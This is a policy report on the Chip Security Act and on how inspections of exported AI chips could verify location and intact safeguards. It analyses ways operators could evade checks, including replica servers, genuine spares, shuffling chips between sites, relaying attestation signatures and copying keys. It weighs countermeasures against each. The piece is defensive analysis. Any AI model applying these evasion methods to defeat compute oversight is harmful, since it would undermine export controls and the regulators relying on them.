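The timing of inspections may soon be a practical question for the US Department of Commerce. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country such as China. In the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the term includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination".

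The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none, according to *Chip Security Act*, a page on the legislative tracking site FastDemocracy. In November, The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* that the Senate had included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had not endorsed it.

On 4 December 2026, Eastland reported that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman and the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Eastland cited unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who said that the Act and two related bills had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century. It had not yet released the final text, so the wording on audits could still differ from the committee's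 version.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) shows in more detail what the bill's supporters wanted in June. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, is one of the Act's sponsors. The amendment's four options are on-site audits, regular statements by a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for, location checks based on signal timing, and any other mechanism that Commerce considers reliable enough. Commerce would choose among them and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It would have 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final.

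The text doesn't specify how often auditors should come, how much notice they should give, or what they should examine. It also covers where the chips are, not the state of their safeguards. An auditor could satisfy the definition by counting the chips and finding them all in the right building, even if the operator had disabled every safeguard.

Huizenga's text addresses tampering elsewhere. Commerce could require companies to report evidence that someone has disabled or spoofed a security mechanism. Within two years, it would also have to assess ways to prevent tampering and estimate the cost of defeating them at scale. If that estimate included how long an operator needs to restore the chips, it would help a regulator decide how much notice to give before an inspection. But Commerce would then have up to two more years to require any improved mechanisms, so they might not become compulsory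 until four years after the Act became law.

The Act also restricts what Commerce could demand. It would not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, and its requirements wouldn't apply to chips in the United States. The Act therefore wouldn't create governed chips in the full sense, but it could create the first regular inspections of exported AI chips.

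### Is "periodic" good enough?

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the word "periodic" and argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because operators could otherwise move incriminating objects before the auditors arrive. She adds that nuclear inspectors use such visits alongside scheduled ones. She says she has no legal experience and did not research the post deeply, but her main point follows from the same reasoning as the interval model.

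She also accepts that "periodic" doesn't necessarily mean at regular intervals. The word would probably allow Commerce to require four audits a year on random dates. The more serious omission is a limit on advance notice. Random audits with two weeks' warning would meet half of Rehman's demand without solving the problem she describes.

How much notice inspectors can safely give depends on what the operator has to undo. If it has smuggled 2,000 chips to another country, it needs days or weeks to bring them back, so an audit with 24 hours' notice would probably find empty racks unless the operator had filled them with something else. Short notice may therefore be enough for the Act's own purpose. If the chips never left and the operator has a firmware attack, even an hour's notice is too much.

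The most obvious argument against unannounced visits is their cost. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more staff at the Commerce agency that enforces export controls, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Those staff would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't mention government inspectors, and it describes on-site audits as something exporters might have to build into their supply chains.

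Even if all ten did nothing but inspect, they couldn't cover many sites. Five pairs, each completing one visit a week for 45 weeks, would make 225 visits a year, enough to visit 56 data centres four times each. The low end of Baker's 2023 estimate of the number of large data centres in the world was 100. Each unannounced visit would probably cost more than a scheduled one, since inspectors have to be ready to travel at any time and can't always combine nearby sites into one trip.

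If exporters arrange the audits, their auditors may not want to find that a customer has misused the chips. An exporter also has a reason to give a good customer plenty of notice. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the dates itself and telling the auditors only on the morning of the visit.

Another objection to short-notice inspections is that they give operators little time to protect confidential material. Data centres hold customers' data and developers' unreleased models, and an operator with two weeks' notice can move or cover them for legitimate reasons. Baker expects companies to fear that inspections would expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs. He thinks the best remedy is to develop methods of checking chips that don't reveal what the chips are computing. Short notice would then be easier to accept, because operators would have less to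 hide before letting an inspector in.

Baker also notes that countries have accepted more intrusive arrangements when they considered the danger serious enough. Nearly all states disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But he thinks states are less willing to accept burdensome checks on AI, because they have tended to treat AI security as a low priority.

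Sovereignty may be the hardest of these problems for the Chip Security Act. The audits would take place in other countries, under a US law that exempts data centres in the United States. A foreign government might accept a scheduled visit that its own officials can attend but object to American auditors arriving without warning. Huizenga's text calls for Commerce to be flexible in countries whose laws restrict the movement of data, but doesn't give auditors a right of entry.

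Commerce has some leverage because it can make admitting auditors at short notice a condition of an export licence. It could then deny future chips to a buyer that refused. That threat would be a stronger incentive for a company that expects to buy the next generation than for a smuggler who needs only one shipment.

Scheduled audits could be a reasonable first step. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and that the early systems helped create the legal powers and habits that later ones relied on. A first round of announced audits could establish who has access to which buildings and what a normal server looks like. But the rules would need to allow for shorter notice later, because a buyer whose contract promises two weeks' warning will probably insist on keeping it.

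## Can an operator pass by showing other chips?

Short-notice inspections work against an operator that needs days to restore its chips, but some operators won't have to restore them. They can show inspectors decoys (fake, spare or untampered devices) in place of the tampered or missing chips. If the decoys are already in the racks, even an unannounced visit comes too late to catch the operator making the swap.

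In the running example, the operator misuses 2,000 of its 10,000 chips and needs five days to disable them. With decoys in the racks, it could run the misused chips for the other 360 days of the first year, compared with about 320 if it restored them before each quarterly inspection. An operator that never shows a chip again can also open its package or cut its circuits, because no inspector will see the damage. But it needs a second place to run the chips, with about 2.4 megawatts of power.

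### Replicas, spares and borrowed chips

The cheapest decoy is an empty housing with the right shape and label. It passes if the inspector only counts servers or looks through a rack door.

A genuine spare is a working chip of the right model that isn't on the inspector's list. The operator might have smuggled it in, or reported it as broken years ago and kept it. It has a valid certificate from the manufacturer, but the certificate identifies it as a different chip from the one the inspector expects. A spare costs about as much as the chip it replaces, so an operator that needs 2,000 spares has to spend about twice as much on the misused part of its cluster.

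An operator can also show the same good chips at two sites. Suppose a company declares 2,000 chips in each of two data centres but has secretly shipped half of the 4,000 abroad. If inspectors visit one site on Monday and the other on Thursday, the company can move the remaining 2,000 chips between visits. Inspectors who record only the number and model of the chips will find nothing missing at either site. Nuclear inspectors guard against the same tactic with nuclear material, known as borrowing.

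### The Super Micro case

The most detailed public account of decoy AI hardware comes from a criminal case in New York. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around NVIDIA's chips. The Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction between 2024 and 2025. "Massive quantities" of servers then allegedly went to China without a licence, including about $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

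The manufacturer's compliance team wanted to see the servers. According to the Department, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones. Some stood in a rented warehouse for a manufacturer audit in August 2025.

The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* dates this inspection to December 2025. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two men unpacking replicas, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and putting the replicas back in the manufacturer's boxes. The Department of Justice doesn't say whether either inspection exposed the replicas.

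According to Nonpro Archive, the indictment also alleges that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for everything it was ordering. A friendly auditor could also undermine the company statements that Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act would allow, because their reliability depends on the person who checked the chips.

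Most of this remains unproven. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. The Indian Express lists them as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave 2 November as Liaw's trial date and described the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, as a fugitive.

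The trial seems not to have started on that date. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reported that it had moved to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. The new date is uncertain because Patel was writing for a small business site. But in mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* still described the allegations as not established in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies.

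If the allegations are true, people with a great deal to lose thought that empty boxes with the right stickers might satisfy two different inspections. Labels can be put on any box, so they don't show where the real servers are. The case doesn't show how well a chip's safeguard resists tampering, because the real servers were allegedly in China and nobody needed to tamper with them. The Department doesn't mention an inspector asking to switch a server on.

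### Making a device prove which chip it is

Switching a device on immediately exposes an empty replica. Inspectors would need to test only a few boxes in a warehouse to catch fraud on the alleged scale. If half the boxes held replicas, ten boxes picked at random would include at least one replica 99.9 per cent of the time. The inspectors would need to see each device calculate something, since a replica with a heater inside would also draw power and give off warm air.

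A genuine spare passes that test, so inspectors also need to identify the individual chip. They can have it sign a fresh random number, as in an ordinary inspection. The spare signs with its own key, which doesn't match the registry.

The operator can pass the check without stealing a key if the declared chip still has its key and is running somewhere else. The decoy passes the random number over the network to the declared chip, then returns the chip's answer to the inspector. Chuang and colleagues did something similar when they presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own.

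Inspectors could time the response, because a chip 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 6.7 milliseconds to the round trip. But a chip in the next hall, 100 metres away, adds less than a millionth of a second, which would be hard to notice in the time a chip takes to produce a signature. Inspectors could more simply unplug the sampled server from the network, make sure it has no wireless connection, and query it through their own cable. This interrupts the server's work, so if each server holds eight chips, sampling 50 chips interrupts at most 400 of the 10,000.

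Unplugging the server doesn't help if the operator has copied the declared chip's key, because a cheap computer hidden in a replica could then give the right answer. A performance test would expose the replica, because the hidden computer couldn't finish a large calculation as quickly as an AI accelerator. The inspector should base the calculation on a fresh random number so that the operator can't prepare the result, and should again disconnect the server so that a real accelerator elsewhere can't do the work. The operator would then need a genuine spare chip for each copied key. A performance test can distinguish an H100 from a cheaper card but probably not one H100 from another, because it measures what chips of the same model have in common.

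Physical fingerprints might close this gap. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying GPUs by differences in their hardware because someone with physical access may be able to extract a stored key. In small-scale tests, their prototype recognised up to 100 per cent of the GPUs it had measured before. This is promising for GPUs without a purpose-built PUF, but small tests can't show how often two chips in a large cluster would have fingerprints too similar to tell apart.

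That rate matters because the operator can choose which spare to show. If a random spare has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing as a particular chip, the inspector will catch almost every substitute picked at random. But an operator with 2,000 spares would find on average two that pass as any given chip. Matches would be even easier to find because the test has to tolerate changes caused by heat and ageing. And if the operator's own software takes the measurements, it may be able to send the inspector old ones.

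Designers can instead build a PUF into the chip and derive its key from it. PUFsecurity (2026), which sells such circuits, says one of its products does this and has passed an independent assessment of its resistance to fault injection and side-channel attacks. The company lists server management chips among the products that use it, but no AI accelerators. A key derived from a PUF is harder to read from a chip that is switched off, but it doesn't prevent the declared chip from answering on a decoy's behalf, so inspectors would still need to disconnect the server.

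The table shows how each kind of decoy would fare if the operator had no copied keys.

| Check | Empty replica | Genuine spare | Same chips shown at two sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading labels | Passes | Passes with a false label | Passes with false labels |
| Switching on and testing performance | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Signing a random number while on the network | Fails unless it can forward the number | Passes if the declared chip answers for it | Passes if the declared chips answer for them |
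| Signing a random number while disconnected | Fails | Fails | Fails at the second site |
| Comparing physical fingerprints | Fails | Fails if the fingerprints are distinctive enough | Fails if the fingerprints are distinctive enough |
| Checking both sites at once | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Fails |

### Ten substitutes or two thousand?

The number of substitutes the operator needs depends on when it learns which chips the inspectors will examine. Suppose the inspectors draw 50 chips at random from the 10,000, of which 2,000 are tampered. The sample will include ten tampered chips on average, and the operator needs a substitute for each that can answer as that exact chip. The number varies between inspections, but 16 substitutes would be enough nearly 99 per cent of the time.

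If the inspectors send their list a day early, the operator may not need decoys. It can restore the ten chips on the list, which takes 20 technician-hours instead of 4,000, and leave the other 1,990 running. Announcing the sample therefore removes most of the protection that slow restoration provides.

If the inspectors choose which chips to examine on the spot and the operator can't swap any afterwards, the operator has to have the substitutes in place before the inspectors arrive. The table gives the operator's chance of passing, assuming that the substitutes are perfect and that the inspectors recognise any tampered chip they examine.

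| Substitutes already in place | Tampered chips still in the racks | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | About 1 in 70,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1,800 | 200 | 36% |
| 1,900 | 100 | 61% |
| 1,980 | 20 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 100% |

An operator that wants a 90 per cent chance of passing needs about 1,980 substitutes if it has to swap the chips before learning the sample, compared with 16 if it can swap them afterwards. Each substitute also has to answer as a particular chip. If that requires a copied key, the operator has to extract nearly 2,000 keys, which is much harder than extracting a few.

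To prevent late swaps, the inspectors should freeze all movement before they draw the sample. They could put a temporary seal on each rack and post someone at the loading doors. If a rack holds 72 chips, 10,000 chips fill 139 racks. At one minute per seal, five inspectors could seal them all in under half an hour. They would also have to watch the aisles, because a practised person can defeat many types of seal in under a minute. But a seal that has to last one afternoon with inspectors nearby has much less to withstand than one left alone with the operator for 90 days.

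The six-hour freeze on all repairs would disrupt an honest operator very little. If 1 per cent of its chips fail in a year, the freeze would delay one repair in about every 15 visits.

The operator could still say that the tampered chips in the sample are away for repair. If 1 per cent of chips are normally out of service, a sample of 50 should include three or more missing chips only about once in 70 inspections. Ten missing chips would be almost impossible to explain this way. Inspectors should therefore count an absent chip as a failed check until they have seen it, and shouldn't replace it in the sample with one the operator has ready. Registries need a similar rule for scrapped chips, since an operator could report chips as destroyed and keep them as spares. An inspector could watch the chips being destroyed to prevent this.

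### Checking several sites at once

An operator can get around a freeze at one data centre by moving chips there the night before. In the earlier example of two sites that share 2,000 chips, inspectors could freeze both sites on the same morning, before either could load a truck. The operator would then have to produce all 4,000 chips at once, however well it could imitate their identities.

Inspecting several sites at once takes more people. The ten additional staff in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate could make five pairs and cover five sites at once, if they had no other work. That would be enough for a small company but not for one with sites in a dozen countries, or for several companies that lend each other chips. The inspectors would also have to arrive unnoticed, which would be harder for five pairs reaching a region on the same evening than for one.

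Simultaneous visits matter less if inspectors can trust the chips' keys. If the same chip has to sign at both sites, its identity will appear in both records, and inspectors can find the duplicate later. They can also check a sample of chips by physical fingerprint. If they record the fingerprints of 50 of the 2,000 borrowed chips at the first site and examine 50 of the same 2,000 at the second, they have about a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one recorded chip again, even if the operator has changed every label and copied every key. This assumes that inspectors can recognise fingerprints reliably, which nobody has yet shown at this scale, so simultaneous checks are safer for now.

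A remote video tour would be cheaper than sending inspectors to every site, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that operators can stage video inspections more easily than physical visits and could use AI to generate the footage. An operator could also film one hall twice and present it as two.

### Location signals between visits

If chips regularly reported their locations, a missing chip could be detected without waiting for an inspector. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA seems to have been more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a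 Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the Act, recalled in an interview with MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this".

Foster supports the bill and said that NVIDIA never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and NVIDIA has since announced that it will make its own location tool compulsory for some customers. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. It is therefore hard to defend calling location verification "infeasible". It is fairer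 to call it "untested" against owners who want to deceive the system, because Alphabet has no reason to deceive its own.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded in September 2026 that location signals were also the cheapest of the Act's options, Infobae reports, citing MIT Technology Review. But they don't provide all the information that an inspection can.

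The signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate given in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites a report by Tech Times. Light covers that distance and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so even small network delays affect the estimate. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but not one data centre from another across town. The signals could therefore have helped against the smuggling alleged in the Super Micro case, but they wouldn't show that a company had moved chips between two nearby sites.

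A boxed server sends no signal, and IAPS notes that delay measurements reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The Southeast Asian buyer claimed to be keeping its servers in a warehouse. A regulator could require every chip to report from its declared site within, for example, 60 days of delivery, and send inspectors to look for any that didn't. Under that rule, thousands of servers that weren't reporting would have attracted attention long before December 2025. NVIDIA's tool might still have missed some of them, because the case involves B200s as well as H100s and H200s, and the last two get no integrity check.

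A copied key also defeats location signals. Voltgrid News reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Tee and Happel developed their fingerprints to address this problem.

Physicists are working on a more fundamental solution that uses pairs of linked photons, which nobody can copy without disturbing them. Portfolio's *Kijátszhatatlan, kvantumtechnológián alapuló biztonsági rendszert teszteltek az Egyesült Államokban* (2026) describes a test at the US standards institute NIST in which two stations 195 metres apart verified the position of a device between them. One of the researchers thinks everyday use could be more than a decade away.

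Even a perfect location signal wouldn't expose the operator in the running example if the operator kept its tampered chips in the right building. All 10,000 chips would report from there on each of the 90 days between inspections, including the 2,000 whose usage meters were off. Each chip could add a fingerprint of its firmware to its replies, but the attack on AMD's processors left such fingerprints valid. The signal also can't show who is using a chip, which matters when customers rent computing power from abroad. If it shows that a chip has left the country, it can't switch the chip off. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect.

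## Which combinations of checks close the gap between inspections?

An operator can pass a location check by keeping tampered chips in the declared building, and can pass a scheduled visit by restoring the chips before inspectors arrive. A regulator can add checks that make restoration take longer, make tampering leave a trace, or shorten the effective interval, which is the time from when misuse begins until an inspector arrives because of it. If a check raises an alarm *d* days after misuse begins and inspectors need *v* days to arrive, the effective interval is *d* + *v* days, however far apart the scheduled visits are.

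### What the published designs assume about visits

The published designs are vague about how often inspectors should visit. In its 2024 report, CNAS expects occasional visits to be enough if tampering leaves evidence the operator can't remove. Ansari argues for a tamper-evident standard modelled on the IAEA's and refers to "periodic or surprise inspections" without giving an interval. If a state attacks its own chips, Ansari expects evidence to turn up in inspections, cross-sections of sample chips, or inconsistencies in the registry. A cross-section could reveal an edited circuit, but probably not a voltage glitch that ended weeks earlier.

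Petrie and Aarne list "randomized physical inspections" alongside intelligence work and incentives for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that people have defeated some older seals, but think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection. They also want maintenance rules that prevent an operator from using repairs as cover for tampering.

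Baker and colleagues say that "random inspections would be needed" unless the chips are tamper-proof. They come closest to addressing an operator who restores chips, because they ask how a regulator could know that the right firmware was present the whole time. One of their suggestions is a counter that rises on every clock cycle while the chip runs firmware without a valid signature. The counter has to be large, because at a billion cycles a second a 32-bit counter would return to zero every 4.3 seconds, whereas a 64-bit counter would last for over 500 years. But the attack on AMD's processors made them accept the attackers' firmware as genuine, so a counter that relied on the same signature check might not have risen.

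Another suggestion is to give the chip a secret when it starts and store it only in memory that loses its contents without power. Restarting the chip to change its firmware would erase the secret, but so would a crash on an honest operator's chip. If chips restart once every 100 days on average, about 59 per cent will lose the secret within 90 days. The regulator would have to issue a new secret after each restart, but this would at least give it a list of restarts that the operator couldn't edit.

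Petrie's embedded off-switches rely on licences instead of visits, so the licence period takes the place of the inspection interval. An operator that can't defeat thousands of circuits at once gets no illicit compute between visits. If the operator can defeat them, an inspector could still compare the number of used antifuses with the number of licences issued. Running a chip for 80 days without its daily licences would leave 80 antifuses unused. The operator could hide this by saving the licences and feeding them to the chip after restoring it, unless the licences expire.

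The limit on unverified chip-hours in Scher and Thiergart's survey of verification mechanisms requires the most from the checks that operate between inspections, because inspectors have to verify what nearly all the chips were doing.

### Is evidence enough, or should chips disable themselves?

The main disagreement is about what should happen when someone breaks into a chip. Petrie and Aarne describe both positions and match each to a different purpose. To verify how an operator has used its chips, they consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient, because nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. To guarantee how an operator will use its chips, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can get through. Evidence of tampering wouldn't deter an operator that has decided to break an agreement openly.

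Tamper evidence may miss reversible tampering, because many of the cheapest attacks leave little or no evidence and the operator may need to alter only a few chips. The argument for relying on it still seems to have some support, because reversible tampering is covert and, as Ansari points out, physical attacks don't scale to thousands of chips.

Evidence can also come too late. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs less than three days to perform 10²⁵ operations, so a trace found on day 90 can't prevent the computation. This is the best argument for chips that disable themselves. Suppose the operator in the running example breaks into 2,000 enclosures and 99 per cent of them disable their chips in time. Only 20 chips would still work, and they would need about 40 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. The operator would also have destroyed about $59 million worth of chips, using Baker and colleagues'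 price of $30,000 per H100.

However, the operator would practise on a few chips first. If it took 50 failures to find a method that worked, the operator would lose $1.5 million worth of chips and could report all 50 as false alarms. The regulator could then infer very little about the other 1,950 from the 99 per cent figure.

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to disable a chip. Charged capacitors, which designers could add to existing accelerators, could send a damaging voltage through it. Antifuses scattered across the chip could make it permanently useless, but only if designers included them from the start. A more experimental option is a coating that burns through critical parts.

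All of these make false alarms expensive. At the earlier rate of one false alarm per chip every ten years, a site with 10,000 chips would lose 1,000 chips a year, worth $30 million, or a tenth of its total chip cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate extra costs of 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulation required it, and 20 per cent with high-level support. Keeping losses under 5 per cent over five years would require less than one false alarm per chip per century.

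An expiring licence is a gentler way to stop a chip. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a GPU without a valid licence runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance, so a mistake means losing some work rather than the chip. But an operator who has disabled the safeguard may have disabled the licence check too. Ansari also expects many states to reject any arrangement in which a foreign government can switch off their chips, and no one has worked out in detail how several governments could share that power.

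Neither a tamper-evident enclosure nor one that disables the chip helps against a firmware attack. An enclosure that disables the chip is most useful against physical attacks quick enough to finish before an inspection. Where physical tampering is slow and involves many chips, a tamper-evident enclosure is cheaper and probably sufficient.

### Doubts about relying on the chip

Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher who studies the governance of computing power, co-wrote the paper *Six Layers* with Baker and colleagues. *Six Layers* is sceptical about safeguards inside AI chips, but notes that its authors don't necessarily agree with every claim.

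Its first concern is that similar products have a poor security record. Researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Chip makers also have commercial reasons to choose speed over security. They can't repair many hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. Ansari also cites a warning by Heim, Anderljung and Belfield that intrusive governance of computing power could infringe civil liberties.

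Petrie and Aarne partly answer the technical concerns. They would put the safeguard in a separate processor, small and simple enough for outsiders to audit, and treat the accelerator as a black box. If the processor sits in a replaceable network card, a flaw can be fixed without replacing the whole accelerator. They also argue that a safeguard only has to make cheating not worthwhile for most operators. Baker and colleagues themselves acknowledge that existing features might be secure enough, and note that breaking into an up-to-date iPhone has become much harder since the mid-2010s.

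These answers address cost and trust better than they address the threat from an owner who has months alone with the hardware. A separate processor still needs an enclosure, and an operator may be able to detach the processor from the accelerator or feed it false data. Heim et al. therefore have good reason to want layers that don't depend on the chip.

### Layers that work between visits

The six layers Baker and colleagues describe are on-chip features, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They class cameras as a supplement because cameras are too easy to get around, or too limited in scope, to serve alone. The table rates the layers a regulator could add to scheduled visits. These ratings are judgements, since none of the layers has been used for this purpose.

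| Layer | Main effect | Money | Secrecy | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident cameras | Trace outside the chip | Low | Staff and screens in view | Ordinary repairs |
| Sealed racks | Trace, with a slightly longer restoration time | Low, but more with spare chips | Little exposed | Repairs and rough handling |
| Network taps | Trace outside the chip, and a shorter effective interval if someone analyses the data promptly | High | Model data exposed | Unknown |
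| Power meters | The same as network taps | Low per site, high per chip | Less exposed | Honest but inefficient work |
| Resident inspectors | Shorter effective interval and almost no notice | High | Outsiders always on site | Probably few |
| Whistleblowers | Shorter effective interval, but unpredictably | Low | Limited by agreed questions | Grudges and misunderstandings |

**Cameras.** Data centres already have security cameras, but a regulator would need ones that reveal interference with the camera or its recordings. The IAEA's inspectors read their devices' logs on site with the owner watching, which avoids sending pictures out of the building. Reviewing footage takes work, and an inspector who watches only a sample may miss the tampering. Suppose technicians spend ten eight-hour days at the tampered racks during a 90-day interval. An inspector who watches 20 random hours from a camera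 facing those racks has a 53 per cent chance of seeing them at work. Software that finds every moment when a rack is open would do much better, but a person would still have to tell tampering from a repair.

**Sealed racks.** One seal can protect a whole rack of chips, which saves money but leaves the operator fewer seals to get past. If a rack holds 72 chips, the operator has to open only 28 racks to reach 2,000 chips, so rack seals add even less to the restoration time than seals on individual chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that operators could use the results within one to three years.

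Repairs may affect more than the 1 per cent of chips a year that this report assumed earlier. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about five interruptions a day. Presumably many of these would need only a restart, but each could give the operator a reason to open a rack.

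A network tap copies some of the data passing between servers, and an inspector compares the copies with the work the operator declared. According to Baker and colleagues, this traffic can reach about 100 gigabytes a second per tap, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Random sampling solves the storage problem. If a tap keeps one part in 100,000, an illicit job that uses the full connection for 80 days still leaves almost 7 terabytes of evidence.

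Interpreting the samples is much harder. Baker and colleagues say no one yet knows how to use them to show that a cluster ran only the declared program. Encryption can make the samples unreadable. Tapping the links between individual chips would also cover work that stays inside one server, but it would require changes to some of the most advanced and secret parts of the hardware. Developers would also worry that a tap could copy their models, so both sides would have to vet the taps and keep the analysis on computers that can release only a small amount of information.

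A regulator can use a power meter to estimate how long the chips were busy, though the meter can't distinguish permitted from illicit training. The regulator then works out how long the declared jobs should have taken and asks about any time left over. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

The result depends on efficiency, the share of a chip's maximum speed that a job achieves. Baker and colleagues say that developers commonly reach about 50 per cent in training. In the example, the operator's 10,000 chips provide 900,000 chip-days over 90 days, and the operator misuses 160,000 of them, or 18 per cent. If the regulator assumes 40 per cent efficiency but the operator achieves 50, declared work that appears to fill all 900,000 chip-days needs only 720,000. The remaining 180,000 are enough to hide all the misused chip-days. If the regulator assumes 50 per cent but an honest operator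 achieves only 40, a fifth of that operator's chip-days look suspicious.

The regulator could narrow this gap by rerunning random parts of the declared jobs on similar chips that it controls. That would need a trusted cluster, and an operator might still be able to fake the records it hands over. Inspectors would also have to look for power cables or generators that bypass the meters. Ansari notes that no published study gives false-alarm rates for detecting AI training from power use.

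A resident inspector works at the site and can reach the racks within minutes, so an operator that needs days to restore its chips would not have time. But the inspector could stand beside a rack and not notice a firmware attack. Covering one post around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, so one post at each of 40 data centres would need 168 people, compared with the ten in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate. Rotating inspectors between sites would reduce the risk that they become too friendly with the operator.

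**Whistleblowers.** A large tampering operation needs many people to keep quiet. If *k* people know about it and each has an independent chance *w* of reporting it during an interval, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *w*)ᵏ.

With *w* at 1 per cent, a crew of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of exposing the operator in 90 days, while a firmware team of five has a 5 per cent chance. The 1 per cent is invented, and an operator would pick people who are much less likely to talk. A moderately sized group can stay loyal for a long time. Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees were involved in changes that let the company's cars pass emissions tests they should have failed.

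Baker and colleagues suggest that the regulator keep a secure office near the data centre and that the operator send many employees there regularly, so that a visit doesn't identify anyone as an informant. Rewards for whistleblowers could help too. The US securities regulator awarded them about $600 million in 2023. But Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people who work on AI, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

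### One site, layer by layer

The running example shows how much depends on the type of attack. The site has 10,000 chips in 139 racks, and the operator misuses 2,000 of them, which fill 28 racks. In the hands-on attack, 100 technicians spend two hours disabling each safeguard and two hours restoring it. In the firmware attack, five people do the same work over the network in a few hours.

Scheduled inspections every 90 days detect neither attack if the restored chips look intact. The table adds one layer at a time and gives the chance that the operator remains undetected after one interval. It assumes that the layers fail independently and that the operator has copied the chips' signing keys and can therefore forge their hourly reports.

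| Layer added | Assumption that carries the result | Hands-on attack | Firmware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled inspections | Restored chips look intact | 100% | 100% |
| Sealed racks | A laboratory examines seals from ten racks and recognises half of the opened ones | 35% | 100% |
| Cameras | The footage is genuine, and reviewers notice the work nine times in ten | 3.5% | 100% |
| Power meters | The efficiency estimate is good enough to expose the misuse half the time | 1.7% | 50% |
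| Whistleblowers | Each participant has a 1 per cent chance of reporting | 0.6% | 48% |

Genuine repairs also open racks, which weakens the assumption about the seals. If 1 per cent of chips fail each year, repairs will open about 23 racks in 90 days, almost as many as the tampering does. Recognising an opened seal is then useful only if the inspector also knows which racks had a genuine repair.

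The cameras can provide that information. At two hours each, 25 repairs take 50 technician-hours, whereas disabling 2,000 chips and then restoring them takes 8,000. A reviewer could notice that technicians spent 160 times as long at open racks as the logged repairs would take, even without understanding what they were doing. Seals and cameras are therefore a good and fairly cheap combination against hands-on tampering.

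They do not help against the firmware attack. Baker and colleagues observe that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational operator will choose the method least likely to be caught. An operator with a firmware attack would use it instead of opening the racks.

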